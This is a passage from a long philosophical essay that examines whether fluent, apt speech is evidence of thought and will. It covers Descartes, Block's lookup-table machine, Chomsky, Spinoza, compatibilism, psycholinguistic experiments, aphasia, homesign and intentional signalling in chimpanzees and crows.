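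Most of these strings are gibberish, so the figure overstates how much the machine would have to store. If only ten words, on average, could sensibly come next at each place, there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, sentences. At about 60 characters each, they would take up 600 gigabytes, which an ordinary hard drive can hold. Anyone who wants to show that storing replies is unworkable therefore has to count conversations, because whether "the second one, please" is a good reply depends on what came before it. If a person makes five remarks and each could be any of the ten billion sentences, the machine needs an entry for each of 10⁵⁰ sequences, which is roughly the number of atoms in the Earth.

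A machine need not store its sentences, however. These rules fit on a postcard:

- A sentence can be a name followed by "left".
- A sentence can be a name followed by "thinks that" and another sentence.
- A name is "Ann" or "Bob".

The rule containing "thinks that" is recursive, meaning that it can apply to its own results. "Ann left" is a sentence, so "Bob thinks that Ann left" is one too, and so is "Ann thinks that Bob thinks that Ann left". Using the rule n times yields 2ⁿ⁺¹ different sentences, and using it up to nine times yields 2,046 in total. There is no longest sentence, because one can always put "Ann thinks that" in front.

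Chomsky, in *Persistent Topics in Linguistic Theory*, concludes that a speaker who uses language creatively must have internalised a system of rules covering an unbounded set of sentences. He credits Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel, Emil Post and Alan Turing, who founded the mathematical theory of computation, with showing how a finite thing such as a brain could generate infinitely many expressions. The calculation rules out any machine that works from a list of replies, but Descartes had no theory of computation and wrote as if machines could work only that way.

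The rules for Ann and Bob don't make the sentences appropriate. A program that followed them would keep printing sentences about Ann whether or not anyone had asked about her. To reply appropriately, a machine would have to work out its words from the meaning of the conversation so far. The calculation doesn't show how a machine could do this, but it also gives no reason to think it's impossible.

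### Block's lookup table

In 1981, the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a list of every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour, all written down by programmers. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each further remark, it finds a conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and again prints the next line. Its replies are always sensible because the programmers included only sensible conversations. Yet Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that its conversation displayed only the intelligence of the programmers.

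The same goes for will. If the machine answers an insult with a joke, a programmer chose the joke beforehand. Someone could make the machine look stimulus-free by storing several good replies to each remark and having it pick one at random. Its talk would then be varied and apt, and nobody would run into its limits in an hour of conversation, but nothing in the machine would be deciding what to say.

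Block's example refutes the sufficiency claim if that claim covers every conceivable machine. It weakens the case for using speech as evidence much less, because the machine could not exist. Its list would run out of atoms after five remarks, far short of an hour's conversation. If a real object talks sensibly for an hour, something more compact than a list is producing its replies, and we have to look at how that process works before we can tell whether it involves thought or choice.

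### Why the use of language may stay unexplained

Chomsky divides Descartes's problem in two. Linguists can study the system of rules that makes speech possible, and he thinks they have made considerable progress. He now traces much of grammar to one operation, Merge, which takes two items, X and Y, and forms the set {X, Y}. A set has no order, so on this account the rules of grammar should depend on how words are grouped, not on which words are next to each other. His evidence includes the sentence "Birds that fly instinctively swim", in which "instinctively" can modify either verb. In "Instinctively, birds that fly swim", it can modify only "swim", although "fly" is nearer.

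The other half of the problem is why a speaker says one thing and not another, which Chomsky says "remains a mystery". He borrows an image from the neuroscientists Emilio Bizzi and Robert Ajemian, who wrote that even for something as simple as raising an arm, researchers have some idea of how the puppet and its strings work but lack insight into the puppeteer.

Chomsky thinks the mystery may be permanent for a biological reason. The genetic endowment that allows humans to grow arms also prevents them from growing wings, and he expects the mind to have limits for the same reason. We may be unable to understand the free use of language, just as rats cannot grasp prime numbers. In The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, the Italian linguist Andrea Moro suggested to him that it was not out of the question that people would never understand this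 creativity. It is hard to deny that we have limits, but it does not follow that this problem lies beyond them. In a case from Chomsky's own history of science, Bertrand Russell observed in 1927 that physics could not account for the laws of chemistry, but soon afterwards a new physics connected the two.

Carchidi argues that speech is inherently hard to explain scientifically, because scientific explanations range between determinacy and randomness, and speech is neither determined nor random yet is still appropriate. But a process can combine determinacy and randomness. Suppose a man thinks of four sensible replies and rolls a die to choose among them. Nobody could predict his answer, yet it is sure to fit. Science can describe all of this, except perhaps how he thought of four sensible replies, and that is a question about intelligence more than about freedom.

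Asoulin rejects the appeal to human limits and argues that explanatory sciences deal with mechanisms, whereas theories of language use are attempts to find laws connecting words with circumstances. This is a fair criticism of Skinner, but it does not clearly rule out a mechanism for deciding what to say, which later scientists might study as linguists now study grammar.

Even if people could never explain why they say what they say, that would not establish that they speak freely. Chomsky holds that a mystery is always relative to some creature, so what baffles rats may be plain to us. By the same reasoning, our inability to explain our speech would be a limit of human understanding, and what we say could still have ordinary causes.

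### Spinoza and La Mettrie on the causes of speech

Baruch Spinoza, a Dutch philosopher who had studied Descartes closely, argued that people think they are free because they are conscious of their actions and unaware of what causes them. The argument is in a note to the second proposition of Part III of his *Ethics* (1677), much of which appears in *The Reading Selection from The Ethics*. His opponents say they know from experience that the mind alone decides whether to speak or stay silent. Spinoza answers that a drunken man believes he is speaking from a free decision when he says things he would have kept to himself sober. Children, chatterers and people in delirium believe the same, although they cannot restrain their impulse to talk.

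Spinoza added two arguments about speech. First, sleepers dream that they are speaking by a free decision when they are not speaking at all, or when their bodies are moving spontaneously. Since the decision feels the same in the dream, the feeling doesn't prove that a waking decision is free. Second, a person cannot say a word unless she remembers it, and she cannot choose what she remembers, so she is free at most to say or not say what she remembers. This limit resembles the one set by a person's range of concepts, but Spinoza went on to deny the remaining freedom too.

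Spinoza also attacked the estimate of the body's powers behind the no-mechanism claim. He wrote that nobody had yet discovered what a body can do by the laws of its own nature, so nobody was entitled to say that it could not build a temple without a mind to guide it. His evidence was sleepwalkers, who do things asleep that astonish them when they wake. Descartes had also used sleepwalkers, to argue that speech is the only reliable outward sign of thought. Spinoza concluded, more cautiously, that people are bad at guessing the limits of what a body can do.

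Chomsky can answer part of this. His argument starts from what people say and our inability to predict it from their surroundings, not from how free a speaker feels. But an observer can make the drunkard's mistake about someone else if she sees no cause for a remark and concludes that there is none. Unpredictable events often have causes, as the fall of a die does.

Still, ignorance of causes cannot fully explain why speech impresses us, because we are just as ignorant about the die, and nobody credits it with a will. The woman's answer fits the man's question, so something in her must be sensitive to what his words mean. That is good evidence that she understands him, but it leaves open whether her understanding and her wishes together made her answer inevitable.

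Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French physician, saw no need for Descartes's exception for human beings. In *Man a Machine* (1747), he described how fever, opium, wine and hunger alter a person's thoughts and character, and he concluded that the soul always depends on the body. He admired the mechanical flute player and mechanical duck built by the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson. He reasoned that the flute player had taken more skill than the duck and that a talking machine would take still more, but that people should no longer regard such a machine as impossible.

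The effects of wine and fever are weak evidence for this, because Descartes could agree that a soul needs a working body to speak, as a violinist needs a violin in tune. The talking machine was only a prediction in 1747, though so was Descartes's denial of it. Vaucanson's flute player gave little support to the idea of a talking machine, because it played a fixed set of tunes, as a list machine would.

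His denial also assumed an idea of matter that later physics abandoned. According to Chomsky, Isaac Newton's theory of gravity showed that bodies act on one another without touching, which the mechanical philosophy had ruled out. Newton, he says, got rid of the machine and left the ghost alone. Locke then suggested that God might have given matter the power of thought, just as he had given it the power of attraction. If Chomsky is right, it no longer means much to say that mechanism in Descartes's sense can't explain speech, because it can't explain the motion of the planets either. A modern defender of the no-mechanism claim has to say which kind of physical system could not speak, and why.

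La Mettrie's view also need not rule out the will. If people are machines, then some machines think, choose and change their minds. Showing that a speaker is made entirely of matter would not show that it has no will, unless having a will requires freedom from causes.

### Speech that is both caused and willed

Compatibilists hold that a person can act freely even if earlier events caused her to act as she did. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume defended early versions of this view, on which people are free when they do what they want and nothing prevents them. Suppose a woman's wish to be helpful, together with a glance at her watch, causes her to say "ten past four". On this view she speaks freely, because her own wish caused her to speak and she would have kept quiet if she had wished to.

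This simple version has trouble with Spinoza's drunkard, who also says what he wants to say at that moment. Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, proposed in 1971 that a person's will is free when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. The drunkard may wish that he did not want to talk. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza later emphasized responsiveness to reasons. If the woman had noticed the stranger eyeing her watch as if he meant to steal it, she would have answered differently or walked on, whereas the drunkard would have kept talking whoever was listening. Spinoza was right that both have causes, but only the woman's words depend on her judgement about whether to say them.

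On this account, apt speech is evidence about the will. Someone whose replies change sensibly as the situation changes is responding to reasons, at least reasons for saying one thing instead of another. The evidence comes from the aptness of her speech, and its unpredictability adds little.

Incompatibilists think that this sets the standard too low. Peter van Inwagen, an American philosopher, argued in 1983 that if the laws of nature and the distant past together determine everything people do, what they do is not up to them, because neither the laws nor the past is up to them. Compatibilists reply that "she could have said something else" means only that she would have done so if she had had a reason to. The dispute is still open, and listening to people talk will not settle it, because the woman's answer would sound the same whether or not the past had determined it. The free use of language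 can therefore support a claim to will in the compatibilist's sense, but it is not evidence for or against will in van Inwagen's sense.

### Lying and silence

Fluent speech may be poor evidence of a will, since the will includes the power to refrain. Spinoza's chatterer speaks fluently but cannot stop. Spinoza remarked that the world would be much happier if people were as able to keep silent as they are to speak, and that they control almost anything more easily than their tongues.

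A lie reveals more than a true answer. When the woman says "five to" although her watch shows ten past four, she asserts something other than what she knows, and her aim of getting rid of the man explains why. A true answer could have come straight from reading the watch, with no decision in between. But a listener, like Cordemoy with his deceivers, cannot recognise a lie from the words alone, because a woman with a slow watch would say the same thing. It would help him to learn, for example, that she gives the right time to everyone except men who seem to be following her.

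Silence is even more ambiguous, since things without a will, such as stones, are silent too. It is evidence of will only in something that could have answered and had some reason to. A clerk who talks about the weather, the trains and his children, but goes quiet whenever a visitor asks about a colleague's salary, is evidently holding something back. If he tells the colleague herself what she earns, it becomes likely that he is keeping a confidence and less likely that he doesn't know the figure.

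Selective silence can also come from a simple rule. A cash machine refuses money to anyone who types the wrong PIN, but the bank made that decision, not the machine. To rule out such an explanation, an observer would need to see the refusals change for good reasons that nobody had anticipated. For example, the clerk might reveal the salary to a doctor because his colleague has collapsed and the doctor needs to know whether the colleague can afford a treatment. This would show that the clerk controls what he says according to his reasons, but Spinoza would answer that the reasons have causes of their own, and that people also dream of keeping secrets.

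## Human speakers whose speech and will come apart

Spinoza's drunkard and chatterer are stock characters, but psychologists and neurologists have since studied how much control real speakers, some of them with brain damage, have over what they say. Their findings can test two of the claims that readers take from Descartes. A person who conversed aptly about anything but had no will would refute the sufficiency claim, and a person who had a will but could neither speak nor sign would refute the necessity claim. Ordinary speakers fit neither description, but they too seem to will only some parts of what they say.

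### How much of a sentence the speaker wills

The woman with the watch says "ten past four" without deciding where to put her tongue. Descartes thought she wills the meaning and leaves the movements to habit, and modern accounts of speech make much the same division. The most influential is the Dutch psycholinguist Willem Levelt's, in his book *Speaking* (1989). Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, explain that models of this kind treat speaking as a series of translations. The speaker first decides what she wants to convey, a "preverbal message" that is not yet in words. She then finds words and puts them in grammatical order, works out how they sound, and finally moves her lips and tongue. Meanwhile she monitors the result, partly by listening to herself, and corrects it if it doesn't match the message.

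Slips of the tongue are the classic evidence for the middle stages. Someone who says "John dropped his cuff of coffee" has pronounced the *f* of "coffee" two words early, so she must already have been preparing the later word. She didn't will the slip, and she may not notice it.

In this model, the will comes in at the start. Levelt wrote that "the mother of each speech act is a communicative intention", meaning the speaker's aim of getting a hearer to believe or do something by having the hearer recognise that aim. He added that his book did not address where intentions come from. His model therefore explains how the woman carries out her decision to tell the stranger the time, but not how she came to make it.

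People in conversation have very little time for decisions. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, put the typical gap between one person's turn and the next at about 200 milliseconds, roughly the length of a syllable. Yet speakers in experiments need 600 milliseconds or more to prepare a single word, and *The Timing of Utterance Planning in Task-Oriented Dialogue* reports over 1,500 milliseconds for a simple sentence. Someone who replies after 200 milliseconds with a word that took 600 to prepare must have started preparing it 400 milliseconds before the other person stopped talking. For a sentence that took 1,500 milliseconds, she must have started 1.3 seconds before.

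According to the review *Timing in Conversation*, a quiz experiment by Bögels and colleagues and several later studies confirmed that people begin to plan an answer while the other person is still speaking. They may not always have to plan as much in advance. Many replies open with a quick "well" or "mm", and *Forgotten Little Words* argues that psychologists have paid too little attention to these words, which may give a speaker time to plan the rest.

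At ordinary speed, the woman starts preparing her answer while guessing how the question will end. Nobody hears the whole question, reviews the possible answers and then composes one. Starting early doesn't make her answer involuntary, any more than a tennis player's return is involuntary because she begins her swing before the ball reaches her. If will required a separate act of deliberation before each reply, most conversation would not be willed.

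A speaker can always take longer to reply, but listeners will draw conclusions from the delay. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to go with refusals and other unwelcome replies. In one telephone call they cite, a man asked whether the other person would be in the office on Monday and, after two seconds of silence, answered "Probably not" himself.

Speakers also have less control over their grammar than they might suppose. A person can describe the same picture by saying "the woman gave the book to the man" or "the woman gave the man the book". If she has just met another sentence with the first structure, such as "a dog brought a bone to a girl", she becomes more likely to use that structure herself. Psychologists call this structural or syntactic priming. Mahowald, James and colleagues (2016), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production*,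 pooled 73 articles with more than 5,000 participants and measured the effect as an odds ratio. If p₁ is the share of descriptions that use a structure after priming, and p₀ is the share without priming, then:

odds ratio = (p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) ÷ (p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀))

Priming multiplied the odds of people using a structure by 1.67 on average when the two sentences had no important words in common. If people would otherwise use the structure half the time, this raises its share to 63%. When the sentences shared a word, such as the verb, priming multiplied the odds by 3.26, which would raise the same share to 77%.

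Most speakers don't know that this is happening. Chang (2025) explains in *Syntactic Priming* that the effect can last through ten intervening sentences and also occurs in people with amnesia, who have poor memory for the sentence that caused it. This is a problem for a strong reading of Chomsky's "stimulus-free", since something the speaker heard a minute ago is influencing how she talks. It matters less for his claim about what people choose to say, because the experimenters had already given their speakers something to describe. Mahowald and colleagues also left out, where they could, any description that used neither structure, so we can't tell from their figures how often a speaker ignored the book and said something else, such as that the woman looked like her aunt.

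### Hearing oneself say the wrong word

Descartes's division, in which the speaker wills a meaning and habit does most of the rest, has held up fairly well so far. In 1991 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that the meaning is always settled first. He argued that if a speaker had a finished message before she found any words for it, most of the hard work would be over before Levelt's model started. He proposed instead that many half-formed phrases compete for control of speech within milliseconds. On this view, we often learn exactly what we are saying as we say it.

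Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, tested the two views by making people say one word and hear themselves say another. They had 78 Swedish speakers do a Stroop test, in which a person names the colour of a word's letters and ignores its meaning. If "green" appears in grey letters, the right answer is "grey". An experimenter in a hidden room recorded each speaker saying "grey" and "green", which sound alike in Swedish (*grå* and *grön*). Four times in 250 trials, he waited for the speaker to say one of these words, blocked it in her headphones, and played her recording of the other at the same moment. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on her screen.

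Speakers detected 32% of the swaps when the recording came within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the spoken word, and about 55% when the timing was worse. The 32% figure includes cases where speakers mentioned noticing something odd only after the experimenter had explained the trick.

Across both kinds of timing, the speakers missed 91 swaps. In 35, they answered with the word they had heard. In 15, they corrected themselves ("I mean grey"). In 27, they gave the word they had really said, but later told an interviewer that they had thought they were correcting a mistake. The other 14 were unclear. Lind and colleagues combine the first three groups and report that speakers took the word as their own in 85% of the swaps they missed. Among all well-timed swaps, including those the speakers caught, the figure is 57 out of 92, or 62%. The 27 cases are the weakest evidence because those speakers explained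 themselves only after the test, when an interviewer asked whether they had made many mistakes.

Lind and colleagues conclude that people listen to their own voices partly to find out what they mean. Their results are good evidence for the narrower claim that a speaker's sense of having said a particular word is partly an inference from what she hears. The on-screen question was about what people had said, not what they had meant to say. A speaker who broke in with "no, grey" took "green" for a slip, so she evidently still knew which word she had intended, or at least which answer was right. To show that people don't know their own intentions, an experimenter would have to change part of a remark that had no correct answer, and then find the speaker defending the new version as what she meant. Researchers have since tried this kind of test on language models.

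Critics objected that Lind and colleagues had excluded every swap that came after a speaker first detected one. When the critics put these back, detection rose to 73%. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, replied that people who know about the trick start listening for it, which nobody does in ordinary talk. They also reported detection for each speaker's first swap alone, before anyone had caught on. The disputed exclusions do not affect this figure, which was 38%, so most speakers were still fooled even though half of those swaps were badly timed.

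The critics also pointed out that a recording of one's voice sounds different from the voice one hears while speaking, so the speakers may simply have confused two voices, as people do in a noisy room. Lind and colleagues accepted that another person's voice might work as well, provided that what it said was plausible. Welp, Hildelbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Rubber voice illusion exposed neural correlates of voice perception and vocal adaptation*, had 60 people say a syllable while a stranger's voice played in time with them. When the stranger's syllable matched theirs, 30 of the 60 agreed with the statement "I spoke what I heard". When they said "bi" and heard "ah", only 8 agreed. Speakers can evidently be wrong about which of two similar and likely words they said, but they don't accept every word they hear as their own.

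### Talking without conversing

Some speech seems to need no decision about what to say. John Hughlings Jackson, a nineteenth-century English neurologist, noticed that patients who could no longer put a thought into words might still swear or produce stock phrases. He distinguished this automatic speech from propositional speech, in which a person combines words to say something. Later neurologists found that many such patients can also count or recite the days of the week. A patient may be unable to say "Thursday" when someone asks what day it is, but get to it by reciting the days from "Monday". If she does this on purpose, she is using automatic speech to carry out an intention, so she may still will the goal even though habit supplies the words.

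Norman Geschwind, Fred Quadfasel and José Segarra described a much more extreme case in 1968. Carbon monoxide poisoning had severely damaged a young woman's brain. In the years she lived afterwards, her doctors saw no sign that she understood speech and never heard her make a statement of her own. But she repeated what people said to her, completed familiar phrases, and even learned new songs. If someone said "roses are red", she would continue with "violets are blue". After her death, the three neurologists found that the main language areas of her brain had largely survived, but that damage around them had cut them off from much of the rest of the brain, a condition they called isolation of the speech area.

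Her case does not refute the sufficiency claim, because she would have failed Descartes's language test. She echoed and completed what people said but did not answer it, so he could have classed her speech with a parrot's. Her case does refute the looser, common assumption that anyone who clearly pronounces grammatical sentences must mean something by them. This conclusion is tentative, because her doctors could judge her understanding only from her behaviour, and such severe damage might have hidden some of that understanding.

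A real counterexample would be a person who conversed sensibly on any subject but had no will. It is hard to see how a doctor would recognise one, because a patient who answered every question sensibly would seem to be choosing her answers. The doctor would need evidence besides the conversation to think otherwise.

### Thinking after language is gone

Aphasia is a loss of language, usually after a stroke. In its most severe form, global aphasia, a person can produce and understand a few words at most. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) summarises studies in which people with severe aphasia could still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations. Similarly, brain scans of healthy people show that the brain's language areas respond when someone hears, reads or produces sentences,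 but not when she does arithmetic, solves a logic problem or thinks about what another person believes.

Rosemary Varley, a British researcher, ran some of the best-known of these patient studies. In 2005 she and her colleagues tested three men whose grasp of grammar was so poor that they had trouble telling who did what to whom in a sentence. All three could still solve arithmetic problems, including ones with brackets, where the answer depends on how the numbers are grouped. These cases show that a person can calculate without a working grammar, but not that every such patient can, and a stroke large enough to destroy language often damages other abilities too.

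None of these tests measures the will directly, but a chess player has to choose. A player who leaves a pawn alone because taking it would expose her king is refraining for a reason. Descartes would not have taken skill at chess alone as evidence of a mind, any more than he took a clock's accuracy as evidence of one, but the range of things these patients can do should have counted under his action test. By dropping that test, he gave up the best outward evidence that a person with global aphasia has a mind.

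Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson concluded in a 2024 review that language is primarily a tool for communication and that thought does not require it. If they are right, the necessity claim fails for individual adults.

A follower of Descartes has two replies. She can say that the stroke damaged the instrument the soul uses to speak but left the soul intact. This protects dualism, but she must then accept that a person can think and choose without being able to speak or sign. She can also point out that these patients once had language, and that it may have given them abilities they kept after losing it. Similarly, someone who learned to swim with a float can later swim without one, but might not have been able to learn without it. This second reply replaces the original claim with a weaker one, that nothing can think if it has never had a language. Cases of adults who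 lost language cannot test the weaker claim.

### Children who invent signs

Some deaf children cannot hear enough speech to learn it, and have hearing parents who do not sign. The American psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow spent decades recording homesign, the gestures that such children make up. A child might point at a jar and then twist her hand in the air to ask someone to open it. Goldin-Meadow found that the children combined gestures in fairly regular orders, and also used them to comment on things and refer to absent objects. Their mothers' gestures had less of this structure, so the children could not simply have copied it.

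Descartes counted invented signs as language, so homesigners are not examples of thought without language in his sense. They support his view, and Goldin-Meadow's recordings are much better evidence than the reports available to him. Homesign may not fully pass his test, though, since a child with a small set of gestures cannot reply to everything people might say.

The same children make it harder to argue that language must come before thought. A child who invents a sign for opening a jar presumably wants the jar open before she has the sign. Descartes could accept this, because he treated signs as evidence of thought and did not claim that they produce it.

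In Nicaragua, homesigners created a full language. Most deaf people there had little contact with one another until the late 1970s, when new schools in Managua began bringing many deaf children together. The teachers concentrated on Spanish, but the children pooled their gestures, and younger children who joined them developed these into a richer system, Nicaraguan Sign Language.

Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that the first generation of signers, by then adults, often had trouble predicting what a person with a false belief would do. Younger signers, who had more signs for thinking and knowing, did better. When the older signers were retested about two years later, they had learned more of these signs and predicted more accurately. The groups were small, and the older signers' wider social life may also have helped. But the result suggests that language can extend what a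 person can intend. The older signers could already want things, choose and refuse, but the new signs may have made it easier to plan a deception.

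## Animal signals and the claim that humans are unique

Adults who lose their language to a stroke can go on thinking and choosing, but they once had a language. Animals never had one, so their case tests the weaker claim that nothing thinks or wills unless it has had a language at some time. Descartes thought that animals' lack of speech showed that they do not think or will. But he treated two questions as one: whether any animal signals on purpose, and whether any animal can express an open range of thoughts.

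The number of different sentences or calls something can produce doesn't show whether it uses them on purpose. A tourist who knows ten phrases of Turkish uses each of them on purpose, but a program that prints endless new sentences about Ann and Bob has no purpose in printing any of them. An animal with a dozen calls might use them on purpose, as the tourist does.

### Signals aimed at someone

A child struggles to open a cabinet and whines. Her mother hears her and opens it. The mother has learned something from the whining, but the child wasn't telling her anything. If the child instead turns to her mother and whines at her, she is asking for help. *Persistence in gestural communication predicts sociality in wild chimpanzees* quotes this example from the American psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues. The whine may sound the same both times, so an observer has to go by what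 else the child does.

In the 1970s developmental psychologists turned such differences into criteria for judging whether infants who could not yet talk were signalling on purpose. Researchers who study animals later adopted these criteria. The signaller should direct the signal at somebody and check whether the recipient is looking, using a touch or a noise if it is not. Then it should wait for a response. *Elephant gestural communication during agonistic interactions* defines this as pausing for at least a second while watching the recipient and doing nothing else. If nothing happens, the signaller should repeat the signal or try a different one, and stop once it has what it wanted. The dog that drops its lead at its owner's feet and then pushes it into her hand meets most of these criteria.

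Behavior that meets any one of these criteria may also have a simpler explanation than intention. An animal may call more when others are near simply because their presence excites it. It may have learned to gesture only at faces, much as Skinner's rats learned to press the bar only when a light flashed. *Investigating intentionality in elephant gestural communication* notes that some male birds display to a watching female until she mates or leaves, but the display may be a fixed routine that evolution has shaped. Schel, Townsend and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality*, therefore recommend looking for several criteria together.

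An animal that meets the criteria for intentional signalling may still have a modest purpose. Schel and colleagues use a scale of Dennett's to separate three possibilities. A chimpanzee might call at a snake merely because the snake frightens it, because it wants the others to move away, or because it realises that they don't know about the snake and wants them to know. Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, held that people communicate in the full sense only when speaker and hearer each take account of what is in the other's mind. By that standard, calling to make the others move is acting for a goal but is not yet communication in the full sense.

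### Chimpanzees in the Budongo Forest

The primatologists Catherine Hobaiter and Richard Byrne spent years filming wild chimpanzees in the Budongo Forest in Uganda. *The Gestural Repertoire of the Wild Chimpanzee* (2011) lists 66 kinds of gesture. In *The Meanings of Chimpanzee Gestures* (2014), they tried to work out what the gestures were for and arrived at 19 purposes.

They inferred each purpose from what made the gesturing stop, which *GesturalOrigins* calls the "apparently satisfactory outcome". If a mother repeatedly shows her infant the sole of her foot and stops when the infant climbs on, the gesture probably means something like "climb on me". This method leaves room for error, because an ape may also stop when it gives up, and the observer decides which outcomes are plausible goals. The standard for calling a gesture intentional can also be lenient. According to *Marmoset prosociality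 is intentional*, Byrne and his collaborators have accepted gestures that met only one of the criteria. But the chimpanzees often had several gestures for one purpose, so an ape whose first attempt failed could try another, as the dog does with its lead, whereas a reflex would just produce the same movement again.

Researchers long assumed that ape calls, unlike gestures, were outbursts of emotion, which is roughly what Descartes thought about all animal sounds. Schel and colleagues tested this assumption about ape calls in the same forest. They covered a model python in real python skin, hid it under leaves beside a path, and pulled it out on a fishing line as a chimpanzee approached. The chimpanzees made three kinds of alarm call. The quietest, a soft "huu", came almost at once, whether or not anyone else was there, so it may well be a cry of fright.

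By contrast, chimpanzees that had seen the snake were more likely to increase the two louder calls when a friend arrived than when another group member did, and they tended to look at a companion before starting. The caller's distance from the snake made no difference. The evidence for the effect of a friend's arrival is thin, since calling increased in only 9 of the 87 pairings of a caller with a newcomer.

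Schel and colleagues also found that when a caller stopped making calls of any kind, everyone else nearby was usually safe, meaning that they had noticed the snake, climbed a tree or moved more than ten metres away. In the ten seconds after the last call, this was true for a median of 100% of the time, against 40% during the rest of the trial. Callers were no more likely than usual to be leaving the snake themselves when they stopped. If fear alone drove the calls, calling should have matched the caller's own danger more closely than the danger to others.

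It is harder to establish whether chimpanzees call because others don't know about the danger. In *Wild chimpanzees inform ignorant group members of danger* (2012), Crockford, Wittig and colleagues reported that chimpanzees called more at a model viper when they were with others that were unaware of it. Schel and colleagues offered another explanation. A chimpanzee that doesn't know about a viper may walk towards it too fast, and seeing this may alarm the one that does know.

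The Max Planck Society's *Chimpanzees fill another's knowledge gap* describes a follow-up experiment in which Crockford and two of her colleagues left out the rash companion. A chimpanzee walking along a path heard a recorded call from another chimpanzee and soon afterwards came upon a model snake. The recording was either a call that chimpanzees give at snakes or a similar call unrelated to snakes. The chimpanzees signalled more after the unrelated call, when the unseen caller seemed not to know about the snake. This is better evidence that they keep track of what others know. Still, a chimpanzee that has just heard a snake call has itself been warned, and it may call less because it is less surprised.

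Taylor, Adue and colleagues (2024), in *The motivation to inform others*, tried to remove surprise by showing nine males the same thing twice, a large mechanical spider unlike anything in the forest. All nine were alone the first time, and five had company the second time. The number that called rose from two to three among those five and fell from three to one among the four who were alone again. With so few animals, this could easily be chance. The males in company looked at the spider for longer, about 19 seconds out of 30 compared with 10, which might help to draw a companion's attention to it. But the comparison is weakened because the males tested alone twice were ones that Taylor and colleagues already expected to find alone. Every companion was also ignorant of the spider, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of an ignorant audience from that of any audience.

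There is therefore fairly good evidence that chimpanzees use some signals to change what others do, and suggestive evidence that they use them to change what others know. Descartes told Newcastle that no animal had ever informed others of something without expressing a passion. A chimpanzee that calls until its friends are safe comes close to doing this. Descartes could reply that the call expresses anxiety for its friends, but most human warnings express a passion too.

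### Crows that call or keep quiet

Laboratory experiments can test the view that animal sounds only express passions. If the view is right, an animal should make the same sounds whenever it is in the same emotional state, and it shouldn't be able to hold them back in response to a signal that has no emotional meaning.

Neurologists draw a similar distinction in people. Some patients with damage to the pathways from the motor cortex cannot smile when a doctor asks them to, yet smile normally when something pleases them. In *Volitional control of vocalizations in corvid songbirds*, Brecht, Hage and colleagues (2019) tested crows for the ability these patients have lost. They trained three carrion crows to wait in front of a white square on a screen for one to five seconds. If a blue square then appeared, the crow earned food by calling within three seconds. If the white square stayed on, the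 crow had to keep quiet. The crows called in response to 91% to 94% of the blue squares and, in ten sessions each, never called when the white square stayed on.

Descartes explained the magpie's "good day" as the effect of its hope for food, and the crows may have called at the blue square for the same reason. To test this, Brecht and colleagues retrained two of the crows with the colours reversed and added a turquoise square that meant food for staying silent. The crows now had reason to hope for food at both the turquoise square and the new signal for calling. In one session described in detail, a crow called at only 5 of 193 turquoise squares. Hope alone cannot explain why it called at one square and almost never at the other.

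The experiment is a direct counterexample to the idea that an animal's calls merely express what it feels, but it doesn't refute mechanism. A follower of Descartes could suppose that training gives a crow one arrangement of parts for each colour, though she would have to add that a few days' practice can rearrange them, since both crows learned the reversed colours in three days.

Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2024) tested three crows in *Crows “count” the number of self-generated vocalizations*. Each crow saw a numeral or heard a sound, made the number of calls it indicated, from one to four, and then pecked an "enter" key to show that it had finished. The crows made the right number of calls well above chance, and their errors were usually off by one.

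Crows took longer to start longer sequences, as if they had more to prepare. A computer program could also use the sound of the first call to predict how many would follow, with about 55% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing. When a crow made the wrong number of calls, its first call usually resembled the start of the correct sequence rather than the start of the one it produced. Liao and colleagues conclude that the crow began with the right plan and then lost track.

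A crow that loses count is a little like a person who says "cuff of coffee". We can call that a slip because she was trying to say something else, and the crow also seems to have missed a target. If so, it has something like an intention, though one that lasts only a few seconds. But the crow calls into a microphone to get a mealworm, and it needn't be telling anybody anything. Its control over its voice is evidence of agency, but showing communication would take other evidence.

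Calling on cue also seems to take crows some effort. In *Switch costs reveal vocal-specific executive demands during flexible action selection in crows*, Liao, Kürble and Nieder (2026) had two crows call or peck depending on a coloured shape. The crows responded correctly on 92% of the calling trials and 98% of the pecking trials. Switching from pecking to calling slowed them down, but switching from calling to pecking made little difference. We wouldn't expect this if every call were involuntary. However, all these crows had long training, so we don't know how often wild crows choose when to call.

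### Nim's signs and Kanzi's ears

The American psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him signs from American Sign Language to find out whether he could learn to make sentences. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979) they analysed more than 19,000 of his combinations of signs. The combinations had some order, since Nim tended to put signs such as "more" in particular positions. But his average utterance stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs while his vocabulary grew to over a hundred, whereas a child's sentences lengthen as she learns more words. His longest utterance had sixteen signs, but only five different ones: give, orange, me, eat and you.

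Terrace changed his mind about the order of Nim's signs when he watched the videotapes closely. Most of Nim's signing followed a prompt from his teacher, and roughly four in ten of his utterances copied all or part of what the teacher had just signed. Children at a similar stage copy in under two in ten of their utterances, and that share falls as they get older. Nim also interrupted his teachers far more than children interrupt adults. Critics replied that dozens of teachers had drilled him in a bare classroom. Later observers found that he signed more spontaneously in relaxed company, but no one has shown that his signing became anything like conversation.

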